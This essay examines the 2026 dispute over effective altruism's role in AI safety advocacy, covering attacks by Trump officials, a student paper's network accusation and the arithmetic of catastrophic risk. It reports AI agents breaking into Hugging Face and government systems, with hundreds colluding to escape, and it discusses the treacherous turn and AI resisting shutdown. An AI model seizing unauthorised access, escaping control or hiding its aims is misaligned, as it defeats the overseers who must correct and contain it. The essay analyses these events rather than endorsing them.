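Trump answered on 14 September by telling Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that "the whole thing is a hoax", according to Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*. The Pentagon's technology office posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, over a picture of Trump saluting. Singer writes in *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz* ("Trump's mistaken war on effective altruism") that he first took the post for satire. Emil Michael, the under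 secretary who runs that office, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". Michael had already quarrelled with Anthropic over a defence deal worth roughly $200 million, insisting that the military have its Claude model for "all lawful purposes", according to a February profile in Fortune (2026).

Gold (2026) reported in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* that by 17 September the administration was running a campaign of pro-AI memes that cast effective altruists as the enemy. Sacks supplied the phrase "Doomer Industrial Complex", which he had coined well before the summer for the organisations with ties to effective altruism that lobby for tougher rules. In November 2025 Fortune (2025) reported his claim that so many Americans distrust AI because of a $1 billion plot by effective altruist billionaires. He counted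 among its backers Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company had gone bankrupt three years earlier.

A memo against effective altruism then circulated in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026), who obtained it for Axios, report in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* that its author was a political adviser to Trump who doesn't work at the White House, though AFP later called it "a White House memo". The memo claims that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and puts "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living". The mention of shrimp refers to a real debate about animal welfare. Rethink Priorities, a think tank close to the movement, has published estimates by which 32 shrimp have the moral weight of one human, though even its critics concede that it doesn't present them as ratios of absolute worth. The memo also places Amodei at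 the movement's founding, which is wrong by any usual account, since he started neither GiveWell nor Giving What We Can.

A second hostile brief about Amodei, of unclear origin, reached Axios just before he dined with Trump on 27 September. It accused him of "deep Democratic ties", according to *Amodei critics target Trump with hit piece before White House dinner* (Curi, 2026). Two days after the dinner, Anthropic and five other companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump on policing themselves.

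The administration was divided. Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, a Wall Street Journal report, describes how Sacks persuaded Trump in May to drop an executive order that would have subjected AI models to a long government review. Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, were unhappy, and Bessent feared that AI-led cyberattacks could wreck the banking system. They got Trump to sign a slimmer version. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) dates the order to 2 June, with a national security memorandum four days later, and reads both as a turn towards caution. Both came more than a month before OpenAI's disclosure. Nobody has suggested that Wiles or Bessent is an effective altruist, so the alarm can't all have come from the movement.

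### An enlightened few

The best accelerationist argument, which doesn't depend on there being a hoax, comes from Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of Palantir, a software company that sells to the military. He made it on X in September, and the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color published his words in Spanish. Sankar compares AI safety to Marxism-Leninism. In his account, the communist vanguard claimed special knowledge of where history was bound to go, much as a new vanguard now claims special knowledge of where humanity will probably go. Both conclude that a small enlightened group must restrict everyone else for their own good.

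Sankar can accept that effective altruists are sincere and still ask who gave them the authority. His question has some force because the field is small. If Congress required outside inspections of AI models now, many of the qualified inspectors would probably come from organisations that share donors and a view of AI's dangers. A company that disagreed with that view would have few other experts to turn to.

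But this argument is about who decides, so it works badly against rules that an elected legislature passes. It also applies to Sacks, who got an executive order scrapped with what Wiles described as a last-minute phone call. His venture firm had to sell some, but not all, of its AI holdings when he joined the government. The argument applies as well to Musk, Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, who were not elected either. According to the Journal's report, they talked to Trump about a plan for an industry-funded regulator and stalled it.

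DataRepublican, a conservative researcher who publishes on Substack, objects, as Torres does, that even a tiny chance of extinction can outweigh everything else in longtermist arithmetic. DataRepublican argues that effective altruists therefore never have to explain how today's AI leads to disaster, and that no harm from a pause, including a Chinese lead, can change their minds. DataRepublican also argues that nobody can calculate the value of the future, and applies Friedrich Hayek's phrase "the pretense of knowledge" to people who think they can.

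Brennan's reply to Torres, that most people worried about AI think the danger is substantial, applies here too. DataRepublican's example also works against the conclusion. In it, research on making viruses more dangerous has a 70 percent chance of preventing the next swine flu and a 1 percent chance of a leak that kills 10 million people. DataRepublican expects many conservatives to refuse. Yet a 1 percent chance of 10 million deaths is 100,000 expected deaths, so someone deciding strictly by expected deaths would approve the research if the next swine flu would otherwise kill more than about 143,000 people (100,000 ÷ 0.7). Someone who refuses regardless is more cautious than that, so people evidently don't need effective altruism to want a dangerous technology stopped. And if the future is too uncertain to calculate, that also counts against the confident prediction that China will win if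 America slows down.

The other main charge is regulatory capture, in which a company shapes its industry's rules to keep rivals out. Erickson, in *The Resurgent Doomers*, argues that Anthropic wants Washington to stop its competitors from advancing before its stock-market flotation and before free models from companies like Meta catch up. Sacks made a more detailed case in August 2026. Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported a body like FINRA, the industry body that supervises American stockbrokers. Sacks called it a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences, because he expected models to wait in line for government tests. The worry is reasonable, because large companies can withstand such delays more easily than start-ups can.

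The charge of regulatory capture explains Amodei's conduct better than Coxon's. NDTV reported that Coxon left Anthropic before his shares vested, so it is unlikely that he was trying to profit by raising their price. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, adds that AI companies discourage their staff from talking about extinction, which they would have little reason to do if the talk were marketing. Mowshowitz shares the staff's worries, and his argument doesn't apply to a chief executive who publishes a long essay on the subject. Still, the employees who resigned in order to speak were probably not seeking regulatory capture.

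### The Stanford Review's network

Most people who suspect a campaign have pointed to funding. DataRepublican says that soon after Coxon's post, right-wing influencers asked on X whether somebody had organised it. One of them, Kevin Bass, traced the funding of non-profits such as METR, others joined in, and the label "effective altruism" came up repeatedly. DataRepublican then announced a map of the whole network. The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, published the most detailed written version of the accusation and claims to have found evidence of a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to win public support for a slowdown.

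The article treats common funding, common belief and coordination as the same thing, but each needs its own evidence. Common funding means that the same donors pay for several organisations, which grant records can prove. It may explain why those organisations exist and how big they are, but it doesn't show that a donor chose what they said in a given week. Common belief means that people hold similar views, which their earlier writings can prove. People who already fear that AI agents will escape will naturally say similar things when some do, even if they have never talked to each other. Coordination means that people agreed beforehand on what to do. To prove it, an investigator would need messages, shared drafts, witnesses, or timing that is hard to explain otherwise. Proving that it was "premeditated" would also require evidence of a plan made before the events it exploited.

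The Review's links look like this when sorted by what they can support:

| Event | Links reported by The Stanford Review | What they are evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Bills in Congress, 23 July | Anthropic ranks second among contributors to Lieu's campaign and first among Obernolte's | Corporate lobbying |
| "Pacing the Frontier", 28 July | Help from two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI; the forum account, conference talk and past job of one Guidelight leader; the past job and a political donation of the other; Encode's grants | Open coordination of the letter; some common belief and funding |
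| METR and Redwood Research's report on Hugging Face, 26 August | Forum accounts, former employers and personal relationships of founders and authors; Redwood's grants | Common belief and funding |
| Coxon's resignation, 8 September | A Wall Street Journal interview 18 minutes before his thread; quick reposts by people in the network | Possible coordination of the announcement |
| Amodei's essay, 12 September | It followed the other events, and rival executives endorsed it within hours | Only the order of events |

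Some of these links are inaccurate. The Review says that Jaan Tallinn founded and leads the Future of Life Institute, one of Encode's funders. Tallinn was one of five co-founders, and another, the physicist Max Tegmark, has been its president and public face. The Review ties Steven Adler of Guidelight to effective altruism through a job at the Roots of Progress Institute, whose founder, Jason Crawford, it calls a "fellow effective altruist". Crawford's institute promotes progress studies, a movement that champions technological growth, and he has asked on the Effective Altruism Forum where the two movements disagree. The article omits that Adler worked on safety at OpenAI until 2024, which seems a likelier source of his views on AI companies. It also says that all 1,200 agents colluded to escape, whereas METR found that about 700 joined the attack.

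The other links the Review draws, including one founder's past romantic relationship, are probably sound but prove little. A forum account opened in 2014 shows an interest in effective altruism, which nobody would dispute the founders of METR and Redwood have. That interest doesn't make their report on Hugging Face wrong, particularly since OpenAI had already admitted the break-in.

Coxon's announcement is the exception. His account was less than a week old and had no followers, yet within fifteen minutes Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes forecasts of AI disaster, had reposted his thread. The Journal had published its interview 18 minutes before the thread, so Coxon had certainly talked to a reporter in advance, and the two had probably agreed on a time, as people with news often do. Calvin and Kokotajlo may have known too, or they may have read the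 Journal and gone looking for the thread. Messages from the days before 8 September would show which. Even if somebody helped Coxon, that would show only that a handful of people coordinated one announcement, not that they planned the letter in July, the bills or Amodei's essay. And nobody could have planned a campaign around the Hugging Face break-in before it happened unless they expected something like it, in which case their warnings were right.

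The Review's method would also implicate its own side. Peter Thiel co-founded both the Review and Palantir, where Sankar works. Sacks edited the Review as a student, later invested in Palantir, and was attacking a "Doomer Industrial Complex" ten months before the Pentagon's post. An investigator using that method could call this a premeditated effort to discredit AI safety. A simpler explanation is that these people know each other and agree.

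There is better evidence of a deliberate strategy, but it is older and was public from the start. In 2017 Jason Matheny, then at a government research agency and now head of the RAND Corporation, told a meeting of effective altruists that government jobs offered "a lot of low-hanging fruit". Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force* quotes him and an unnamed former defence official, who says Matheny has since placed people who share his view of AI into jobs in government and at its contractors. RAND replied that he encourages talented young people to enter public service. In November 2025 the Washington Examiner reported that a non-profit with links to effective altruism had put fellows in key government offices. This is coordination, since somebody chose and placed the fellows, and voters may reasonably want to know who pays them. Other movements also place their people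 in government, including the one that brought Sacks to the White House.

Mowshowitz attributes what happened that summer to a "preference cascade", in which people who had kept their worries to themselves speak up once they see others doing so, rather than to a campaign. A campaign should mostly move people whom the network had already reached, while a cascade should also move people with no ties to it. Mowshowitz gives examples of both. Representative Greg Casar came to take extinction seriously through a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, so advocates did persuade him, though in print and under their own names. But Mowshowitz also cites a poll by David Shor in which 64 percent of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival, which is more people than anyone could recruit through a forum. AI ranked only 22nd of 39 issues in importance to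 voters in the same poll, so the cascade had not gone very far.

### Opposite conclusions from the same donors

The accelerationists and the AI ethics critics trace funding to many of the same people. Tallinn, Bankman-Fried and Dustin Moskovitz appear both on Gebru's list of billionaires and in the Review's network. Both groups of critics suspect that companies warn about AI for commercial reasons, although Gebru thinks the warnings advertise the product and Sacks thinks they are meant to win favourable regulation. The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* criticises the movement's appeal to the rich, as Gebru does, and points out that effective altruists and the Trump-aligned right partly overlap, though they are now feuding over AI safety.

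Gebru says effective altruist money sped AI up by helping to create OpenAI and Anthropic, whereas Sacks says it pays for lobbying that would slow AI down. Each has evidence. Open Philanthropy, Moskovitz's foundation (now called Coefficient Giving), reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and donors from the same circle later funded Redwood, which helped investigate OpenAI's agents. The money may well have sped AI up at some times and slowed it down at others.

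From there the two groups reach opposite conclusions about regulation. The ethics critics want binding rules for the companies because they object to billionaires steering AI in any direction. The accelerationists object to only one set of billionaires, and their remedy leaves the others free to do as they like. Both groups sometimes argue as if a campaign's funding showed whether a law on testing AI models would work, when it is only a reason to read the campaign's proposals carefully.

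Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), an AFP report from 9 November, said that the New York Post had called the movement a "wacky cult" and the Daily Caller had called it "The AI Doomsday Cartel", while its leaders said they needed to explain themselves better. On 1 December, Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic* (2026), an admiring article about Sacks, was still making his case that Anthropic hypes the danger to capture its regulators. In the article, Sacks says his biggest worry is that a company will train a superintelligence to think of itself as a new species, free to reject its creators' instructions. He blames Anthropic's design choices for this risk, as Gebru might, but the risk he describes is loss of control, which AI safety researchers have been warning about for years.

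## The AI safety case for putting catastrophic risks first

Many people in AI safety believe that preventing an AI catastrophe should come before correcting the harms that AI ethics studies. Their case depends on the claims that advanced AI could plausibly kill everyone and that such a catastrophe deserves priority even if it probably won't happen. Someone can accept the first claim and doubt the second, because the second also depends on how far money and effort can reduce the risk.

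### Why an advanced AI might be dangerous

A compact argument for the first claim comes from Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician whose sympathies lie mostly with the safety side, relies on three premises:

- People can build a machine vastly better than any human at the skills needed to take over the world.
- They can do it in the not-too-distant future.
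- Unless its makers take care to align its goals with human values, it may develop very different goals and put them ahead of human welfare.

Häggström supports the first premise by pointing to evolution, which produced human intelligence by crude trial and error and is unlikely to have found the best possible mind. Engineers can imitate the process, and they have the brain as a template. He also cites Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, which had a median date for transformative AI three decades away. By 2024 many estimates had fallen below ten years. Häggström remarks that estimates are shorter among people closer to San Francisco, which may mean that people there know more or that they mostly talk to each other.

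The third premise rests on two ideas associated with Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any final goal is compatible with any level of intelligence, so a highly intelligent machine could have making paperclips as its only goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that machines with very different final goals would still pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as gaining resources and avoiding being switched off. An intelligent enough machine might also hide its aims until it was strong enough to win, which Bostrom calls the "treacherous turn". Passing a safety test would then prove little. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon objected that a sufficiently intelligent AI would work out that killing people for paperclips is wrong. Häggström replies that this confuses facts with values, since the machine could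 know what people think of killing and not care.

The reply seems right, but another part of the third premise is weaker. Häggström argues partly from how few of all possible goals include human welfare. But companies train models on human writing and reward behaviour that people approve of, which presumably makes some goals much more likely than others. The training could still go wrong, and Häggström can fairly say that nobody had presented a convincing plan for alignment. However, the premises only support the conclusion that a catastrophe is possible, and don't establish whether its probability is 50 percent or one in a thousand.

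### With longtermism and without it

The longtermist argument for giving this danger priority also has a few premises:

1. A person's life matters equally, whenever that person lives.
2. If humanity survives, the people still to be born could vastly outnumber those alive now.
3. Extinction would be a loss of all those lives.
4. People today can make extinction less likely.

Even a slight reduction in the chance of extinction may therefore do more good than almost anything else. In his column about Trump, Singer says that some effective altruists reasoned this way and concluded that preventing extinction should be the highest priority.

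The third premise is easy to miss, and many people reject it. They agree that we shouldn't poison the water of people who will live in 2200, but don't think we owe anyone the chance to be born. In their view, extinction is terrible mainly because of the harm to the people it kills.

The argument is strong even if it counts only the roughly 8 billion people alive now. A 1 percent chance of killing all of them amounts to 80 million expected deaths, roughly the death toll of the Second World War. "Expected" means an average over the possibilities, since in 99 cases out of 100 nobody dies. Accepting this argument requires no view about the far future, only the belief that people should take precautions against unlikely disasters, as they do when they insure a house.

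Häggström still thinks the longtermist argument is valid, but he no longer likes using it in public. He thinks talking about people millions of years from now is a roundabout way to argue that AI may kill us and our families within years, and that it may lead listeners to conclude the matter isn't urgent. He cites Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who take a similar view in a 2023 paper on how much governments should pay to prevent catastrophes.

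The two versions recommend different things once the probabilities get small. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 trillion people will live in the future if humanity survives:

| Cut in the chance of extinction | Expected deaths prevented among 8 billion living people | Expected lives saved among 10 trillion future people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 80 million | 100 billion |
| 1 in a million | 8,000 | 10 million |
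| 1 in a billion | 8 | 10,000 |

For someone who counts only living people, a 10 percent chance of a pandemic that kills 800 million is as bad as a 1 percent chance of extinction. A longtermist would think the extinction risk far worse, because humanity would recover from the pandemic. Without longtermism, AI risk has to be compared with pandemics and nuclear war by the expected harm to living people, and it might rank lower.

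### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

Effective altruists don't choose causes by size alone. As Yáñez-Richards (2026), in *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA*, explains, they favour problems that are large, tractable and neglected, and preventing pandemics is her example. The three parts of the test are easiest to understand as a multiplication:

good done per extra dollar = (good done by solving 1% of the problem) × (% of the problem solved by 1% more resources) × (% increase in resources per extra dollar)

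The three factors are scale, tractability and neglectedness. Neglectedness matters because the first money spent on a problem usually achieves the most. Another $1 million increases spending by 2 percent on a problem that already receives $50 million a year, but by only 0.02 percent on one that receives $5 billion.

AI risk used to do extremely well on scale and neglectedness, because it threatened everyone alive and for years hardly anyone worked on it. It did worse on tractability until machine-learning researchers found problems they could experiment on. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reports that many effective altruists then took jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They believed that AI could help humanity enormously but might well destroy it unless somebody found a way to keep it obedient.

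A comparison with global health charities, such as those that supply malaria nets, shows how much the case depends on tractability. Singer writes in his column that donors have given more than $2.6 billion to charities recommended by GiveWell and that this should save over 340,000 lives, or about $7,600 a life. *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (Singer, 2026) gives $1.4 billion for the same number of lives, or about $4,100 a life. At a round figure of $5,000 a life, a $10 billion programme on AI safety would have to save 2 million lives in expectation to match the charities. In a world of 8 billion people, that means cutting the chance of everyone dying by one in 4,000. The programme would save ten times as many lives per dollar as the charities if it cut the chance by one in 400, but only a tenth as many if it cut it by one in 40,000.

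Nobody can tell which of these is closest to the truth. Researchers can compare deaths in villages with and without mosquito nets, but they can't compare history with and without an AI safety programme. Outsiders therefore have to rely on the judgement of people in the field. Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott studied how effective altruists categorise, rank and measure causes. Their paper, *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*, argues that claims to technical and scientific expertise are central to how the movement justifies its giving. Such claims are probably more central for AI than for malaria, where doubters can look up the trials.

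### Objections to the arithmetic

Torres and DataRepublican's objection to tiny probabilities works well against the right-hand column of the table, where a one-in-a-billion change is still worth 10,000 lives. It is much weaker against the version limited to living people. There are only 8 billion of them, so a tiny change in probability saves few lives in expectation. A one-in-a-billion change saves eight, and nobody would spend $10 billion on that.

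Another objection is that the probabilities are invented. Nobody has data on how often superintelligent machines cause human extinction, so "1 percent" is a guess. Safety advocates can reply that governments have to decide what to do even without an estimate. A government that does nothing about AI is acting as if the risk were close to zero, which is also a guess, and the lack of data doesn't support it. Advocates can also ask what probability would change a sceptic's mind. Someone who wouldn't board a plane with a 1 percent chance of crashing has some reason to worry about AI, even if the true risk is uncertain.

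The reply is a good argument against complacency, but it doesn't justify ranking catastrophic risks above other causes. A 1 percent chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths, while a 0.01 percent chance means 800,000, and we have no way to tell which estimate is right. Worse, an intervention may raise the risk, as effective altruists may have done when they helped to start OpenAI and Anthropic. If someone can't tell whether a project makes extinction more or less likely, multiplying by 8 billion people, or by 10 trillion, only makes the mistake bigger. This seems the most serious objection to the case for priority, because it applies with or without longtermism and even to people who think the danger is large.

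AI risk seems less neglected in 2026 than it used to be. Forlini reports a Politico poll in which 63 percent of Americans said AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, and the heads of the leading AI companies have asked for a slowdown. Funding may also increase. Pirate Wires' *Meet Effective Altruism's New Kingmakers* (2026), a hostile article, estimates that IPOs by OpenAI and Anthropic could release well over $100 billion that shareholders have pledged to philanthropy. If 1 percent of that went to AI safety, the field would receive more than $1 billion.

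Safety advocates can answer that public worry doesn't solve the problem, and that the money depends on stock market listings that had not happened when the article appeared. Both points are fair, but the argument from neglect was much stronger when almost nobody had heard of the problem, and advocates now have to make it project by project. Some technical questions may have only a handful of people working on them, while another open letter about extinction adds little to those already published. By the same test, effective altruists would have to consider whether the next $100,000 might be better spent on studying what filtering violent text does to data workers, if few others will pay for it.

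### How AI safety advocates see AI ethics

AI safety advocates most often say that the concerns of AI ethics are real but smaller than their own. Geoffrey Hinton called the prospect of machines replacing us "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination", and added that bias and discrimination are happening now and need urgent attention. Häggström complains that Gebru and Torres quoted the remark without its last fourteen words, which contain the concession. He also says that the safety researchers he talks to almost never object to the work AI ethicists do, but are annoyed by the demand that they stop talking about extinction.

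One answer from AI ethics researchers is that problems called "smaller" get postponed and may never be dealt with. Roytburg and Miller call this "deferred justice", because fairness has to wait until somebody has dealt with a speculative danger. *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), by AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decisions, describes longtermism as the idea that the probability of extinction should outweigh present improvements such as building a hospital. In *Doing good in an age of big tech and declining democracy* (2026), the philosopher Alice Crary calls longtermism "toxic" and argues that it encourages people to play down the harm and environmental damage that large AI companies do.

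These answers are aimed at longtermism, so they don't apply directly to the claim about 80 million expected deaths. A better answer is that counting deaths leaves out much of what AI ethics is about. A man arrested because of a false face match hasn't died, and he would add almost nothing to any total, but the police have wronged him and owe him a remedy. The New Republic similarly doubts that there is any objective way to weigh benefits to different people. Most people accept that some duties don't depend on totals; a court, for example, doesn't postpone a wrongful-arrest case because the money could prevent more suffering elsewhere. Someone can therefore think extinction is the larger danger and still deny that it should always take priority for funding and regulators' attention.

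Safety researchers' second complaint, which Roytburg and Miller call the scoping argument, is that AI ethics produces recommendations that engineers find hard to carry out. A team told to make a model "just" or "inclusive" doesn't know what to change in the model's architecture or training, or how to tell when it has finished. The complaint is sometimes fair, since "centre the affected community" could mean anything from surveying the community to giving it a veto.

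But the argument assumes that the remedy should be a change to the model. Suppose a welfare office uses a program to flag fraud. An ethics researcher may recommend that the office tell claimants why it has flagged them, let them appeal to a person, and stop using the program if too many appeals succeed. These recommendations are specific, and none involves retraining a model. Roytburg and Miller explain that AI ethics looks for remedies in regulation, institutions and the participation of the people affected. When the model does need to change, ethics researchers can be exact about that too, as Buolamwini and Gebru were about facial recognition.

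The scoping argument also applies to AI safety itself, because "aligned with human values" is no more precise than "just". *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* couldn't fully define its penalty for side effects without first defining what counts as doing nothing. Safety researchers often use benchmarks and red-teaming as stand-ins for the values they can't specify. Critics call this "safetywashing" when a good score is weak evidence of safety. Both fields have vague aims and some precise measurements that don't always capture those aims.

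The harshest complaint is that leading figures in AI ethics dismiss what the technology can do. Häggström cites Meredith Whittaker, who called existential risk "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story", and Melanie Mitchell, who called it "just science fiction" in a 2023 debate. He answers that a moon landing was science fiction in 1920. He also says that AI ethicists rarely explain which premise of the argument for existential risk is wrong, and that when they do, as Virginia Dignum did in a debate with him, their reasons are unsound when examined. Readers may want to check this assessment, since he took part in that debate.

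Häggström then suggests why they persist, in what he admits is the most speculative part of his essay. They may have begun with jokes about the Terminator films and come to believe them. Those who see society as a conflict between privileged and marginalised groups may also find it hard to take in a danger that would kill everybody equally. These explanations have the same fault as Gebru's account of how Yoshua Bengio became a "doomer", because they explain an opinion without showing that it is false.

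AlgorithmWatch answers that confident predictions about AI are suspect. It quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying "We are now confident we know how to build AGI", and says he claimed that AGI could arrive in 2025. The year ended without any agreement that it had. AlgorithmWatch also objects that talk of AGI treats it as inevitable, although companies choose to build it and governments can stop them. This objection works against Altman but is weak against safety advocates who want a slowdown, since they don't think AGI is inevitable either. It also doesn't show that the systems aren't improving. Häggström mentions a 2023 paper that listed GPT-4's reasoning mistakes as proof that it couldn't reason, and he asks whether humans never make such mistakes. Mistakes made by GPT-4 are also weak evidence about the models of 2026. The safety side has the stronger argument here, and AI ethics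 researchers would lose nothing by conceding the point, because they also worry about capable systems controlled by unaccountable companies.

### What the incidents of 2026 changed

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Representative Ted Lieu said the danger of advanced AI was "no longer theoretical", according to The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*. Singer also lists a hack of an Australian government health database by OpenAI's agents, and other hacks by Anthropic's agents. He writes that effective altruists were right when they warned ten years ago that AI would not necessarily do what people wanted.

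They were right about that. Critics who called loss of control a fantasy now have to explain several cases in which companies lost control of their own agents. The incidents also support one part of Häggström's third premise. Instrumental convergence predicts that a machine will seek access and resources it wasn't given if they help with its task, and OpenAI's agents sought them at Hugging Face.

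Extinction requires much more than a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, which people noticed, investigated and published reports about. Machines would have to be vastly better than people at taking over the world, and people would have to fail to stop them in time. Singer makes the two seem closer than they are by defining "misaligned" as a propensity to want to destroy humanity. Researchers use the word for any system whose goals differ from those its makers intended, including an agent that cheats on a test but doesn't want to kill anyone.

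How much the incidents should change someone's mind depends on what that person expected. Suppose someone put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1 percent before the summer, and thought such break-ins twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. The odds go from 1:99 to 2:99, so the new estimate is about 2 percent. Someone who expected break-ins in either case, because companies hurry and their software has holes, has no reason to change the estimate but does have reason to want the companies inspected.

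### Effective altruists answer their critics

Effective altruists disagreed about whether to reply to the September attacks. In a discussion on the movement's forum titled *AI Czar attacks EA. (Again.)*, a conservative member called it the worst public-relations crisis in the movement's history and asked whether the big organisations were "asleep at the wheel". Others thought that replying to Trump would only invite more attacks. One noted that Wikipedia's page on effective altruism had drawn far fewer readers than during the FTX collapse. Another calculated that the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the movement without directing it, had spent about 4 percent of its 2025 budget on communications and marketing, and suggested 10 to 15 percent. The centre's media manager replied that her team was "working hard to meet the moment well". A member worried that some leaders secretly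 welcomed Trump's hostility because it would attract young people on the left. The conservative thought this would be a disaster for a movement that had tried for 15 years to stay out of party politics.

By November the leaders were talking to reporters. Zachary Robinson, who runs the centre, told AFP that the movement's ideas are "just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them sometimes", according to Khaleej Times. He said it was wrong to equate effective altruism with AI safety. AI safety gets the most emphasis now, but global health and development has received much more money for many years. Sjir Hoeijmakers of Giving What We Can said it was good that the movement had no leader, even if this meant that "sometimes the story doesn't get told".

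Singer's defence is more combative. He contrasts the lives saved by GiveWell's charities with the Trump administration's cuts to foreign aid, and accuses the critics of bad faith. He says he is "not an AI doomer" and that AI can go well. This is an effective reply to the charge that the movement cares more about shrimp than families, but it mostly concerns malaria charities. Their success in distributing bed nets is not evidence about whether AI might kill everyone, or whether effective altruists should have so much say over AI policy.

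Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) argues that the movement's money increasingly goes to other effective altruists rather than to the distant strangers it promised to help. It notes that Manifund, a fundraising body in the movement, had hired Caroline Ellison, who was convicted of fraud after FTX collapsed, despite considerable uproar. Jacobin and Robinson could both be right, since global health may still receive the larger share of the money while the rest goes to insiders.

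The Economist put the movement on its cover in October, with an editorial that the Hindustan Times reprinted as *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*. The editorial calls the movement "admirable, but dangerous". It admires the movement's charitable origins, respect for evidence and repeated success in predicting how fast AI would progress, and accepts that AI poses risks to humanity. Many of the recent incidents, it says, resemble scenarios that effective altruists described on their blogs years ago, and in late September OpenAI dropped the release of a model that had looked too dangerous in testing.

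The Economist's editorial objects mainly to the calculations. It argues that nobody can weigh the interests of billions of people, let alone trillions of future ones, without enormous margins of error. It shares Torres's worry about small chances of extinction, and adds that someone who adds up humanity on a spreadsheet may lose sight of the dignity of the individual. It also argues that when reasoning leads to an intolerable conclusion, such as that insects matter more in total than people, one of the steps must be wrong, whereas effective altruists tend to enjoy such conclusions.

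This objection is persuasive about insects and trillions of future people, but less so about AI, because "don't build a machine that may kill us" is not an intolerable conclusion, and nobody needs a theory of population to reach it. Only The Economist's last objection would hold even if the arithmetic were right. It fears that controlling AI will give effective altruists great power, and that many of them in Silicon Valley believe only they can be trusted with it. The Economist worries that a small group of people could pursue a single, fatally wrong objective, as effective altruists fear a machine will.

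## How much effective altruism shapes AI safety advocacy

The Economist fears the power that effective altruists may gain over AI, while Gebru and Sacks both think they already have too much. It is hard to say who is right, partly because "influence" can mean several things. A movement can start a field, fund it, supply its staff or decide what they work on, and evidence for one of these isn't evidence for the others.

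### Two studies that looked in different places

The most detailed academic study is *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues, published in 2024 in the same special issue of First Monday as Gebru and Torres's paper. Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, why they wrote it. As a graduate student at Berkeley, she kept meeting people with these ideas and thought they were tightly knit but outside the mainstream. Then in 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried began giving them large sums through his FTX Future Fund. Some computer science professors used his money to get out of a semester's teaching and, by her account, thought of it as just another grant.

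Her team began by looking at who the Future Fund paid, she explained in *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink. They concluded that effective altruists, longtermists and students of existential risk had merged into one "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. The study's abstract, reproduced by Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, lists the practices that sustain this community: career advice, web forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions.

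Ahmed's example of career advice is 80,000 Hours, the movement's careers service. Its job board has listed posts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the British government as ways to prevent an AI catastrophe. On the forums, newcomers can discuss such fears without being laughed at. Members also post research papers there without peer review, and others quickly build on them. Forecasters express these fears as numbers that outsiders can repeat. Hendrix recalls that Senator Chuck Schumer asked each guest at one of his forums on AI for their "p(doom)", or probability of disaster.

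The Future Fund's contest is an example of both a prize competition and forecasting. *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* gave a 20 percent chance of AGI being developed by 2043 and a 60 percent chance by 2100. If AGI came by 2070, the fund estimated a 15 percent chance that humanity would lose control of it and go extinct or lose most of its potential. Since the chance of AGI by 2070 must lie between 20 and 60 percent, these estimates imply a 3 percent (0.2 × 0.15) to 9 percent (0.6 × 0.15) chance of a catastrophe from AGI built by then. The fund offered $500,000 to anyone whose published analysis moved its 15 percent estimate down to 7 percent or up to 35 percent.

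The fund offered as much for arguments that lowered its estimate of the risk as for arguments that raised it, which suggests it was not trying to enforce a dogma. But entrants had to change the fund's own probability estimates, which left little room for anyone who thought it meaningless to put a probability on extinction. The fund also asked entrants to post or link their work on the Effective Altruism Forum, LessWrong or the AI Alignment Forum, although it accepted work published elsewhere.

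Ahmed's study is more useful as a description of the community than as a measure of its influence. It starts with people an effective altruist paid, so it was bound to find effective altruism and can't show how much of AI safety lies outside it. Ahmed says that not all the people she has interviewed identify as effective altruists or believe in longtermism. She also says that the community uses the think tanks and polling organisations it sets up as other groups always have. The contributors to the special issue reviewed one another's papers, so the study may not have had the hostile referees that critics recommend for AI safety.

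Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, started from the published literature instead. On 1 November 2023 they searched two large academic databases for papers on AI or machine learning whose title, abstract or keywords contained a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", plus a term about designing, deploying, operating or retiring a system. They found 2,666 papers this way and 117 more by following citations from 11 influential papers, including *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They then discarded papers that were not mainly about AI, gave no clear safety motive or applied only to one narrow use, which left 383.

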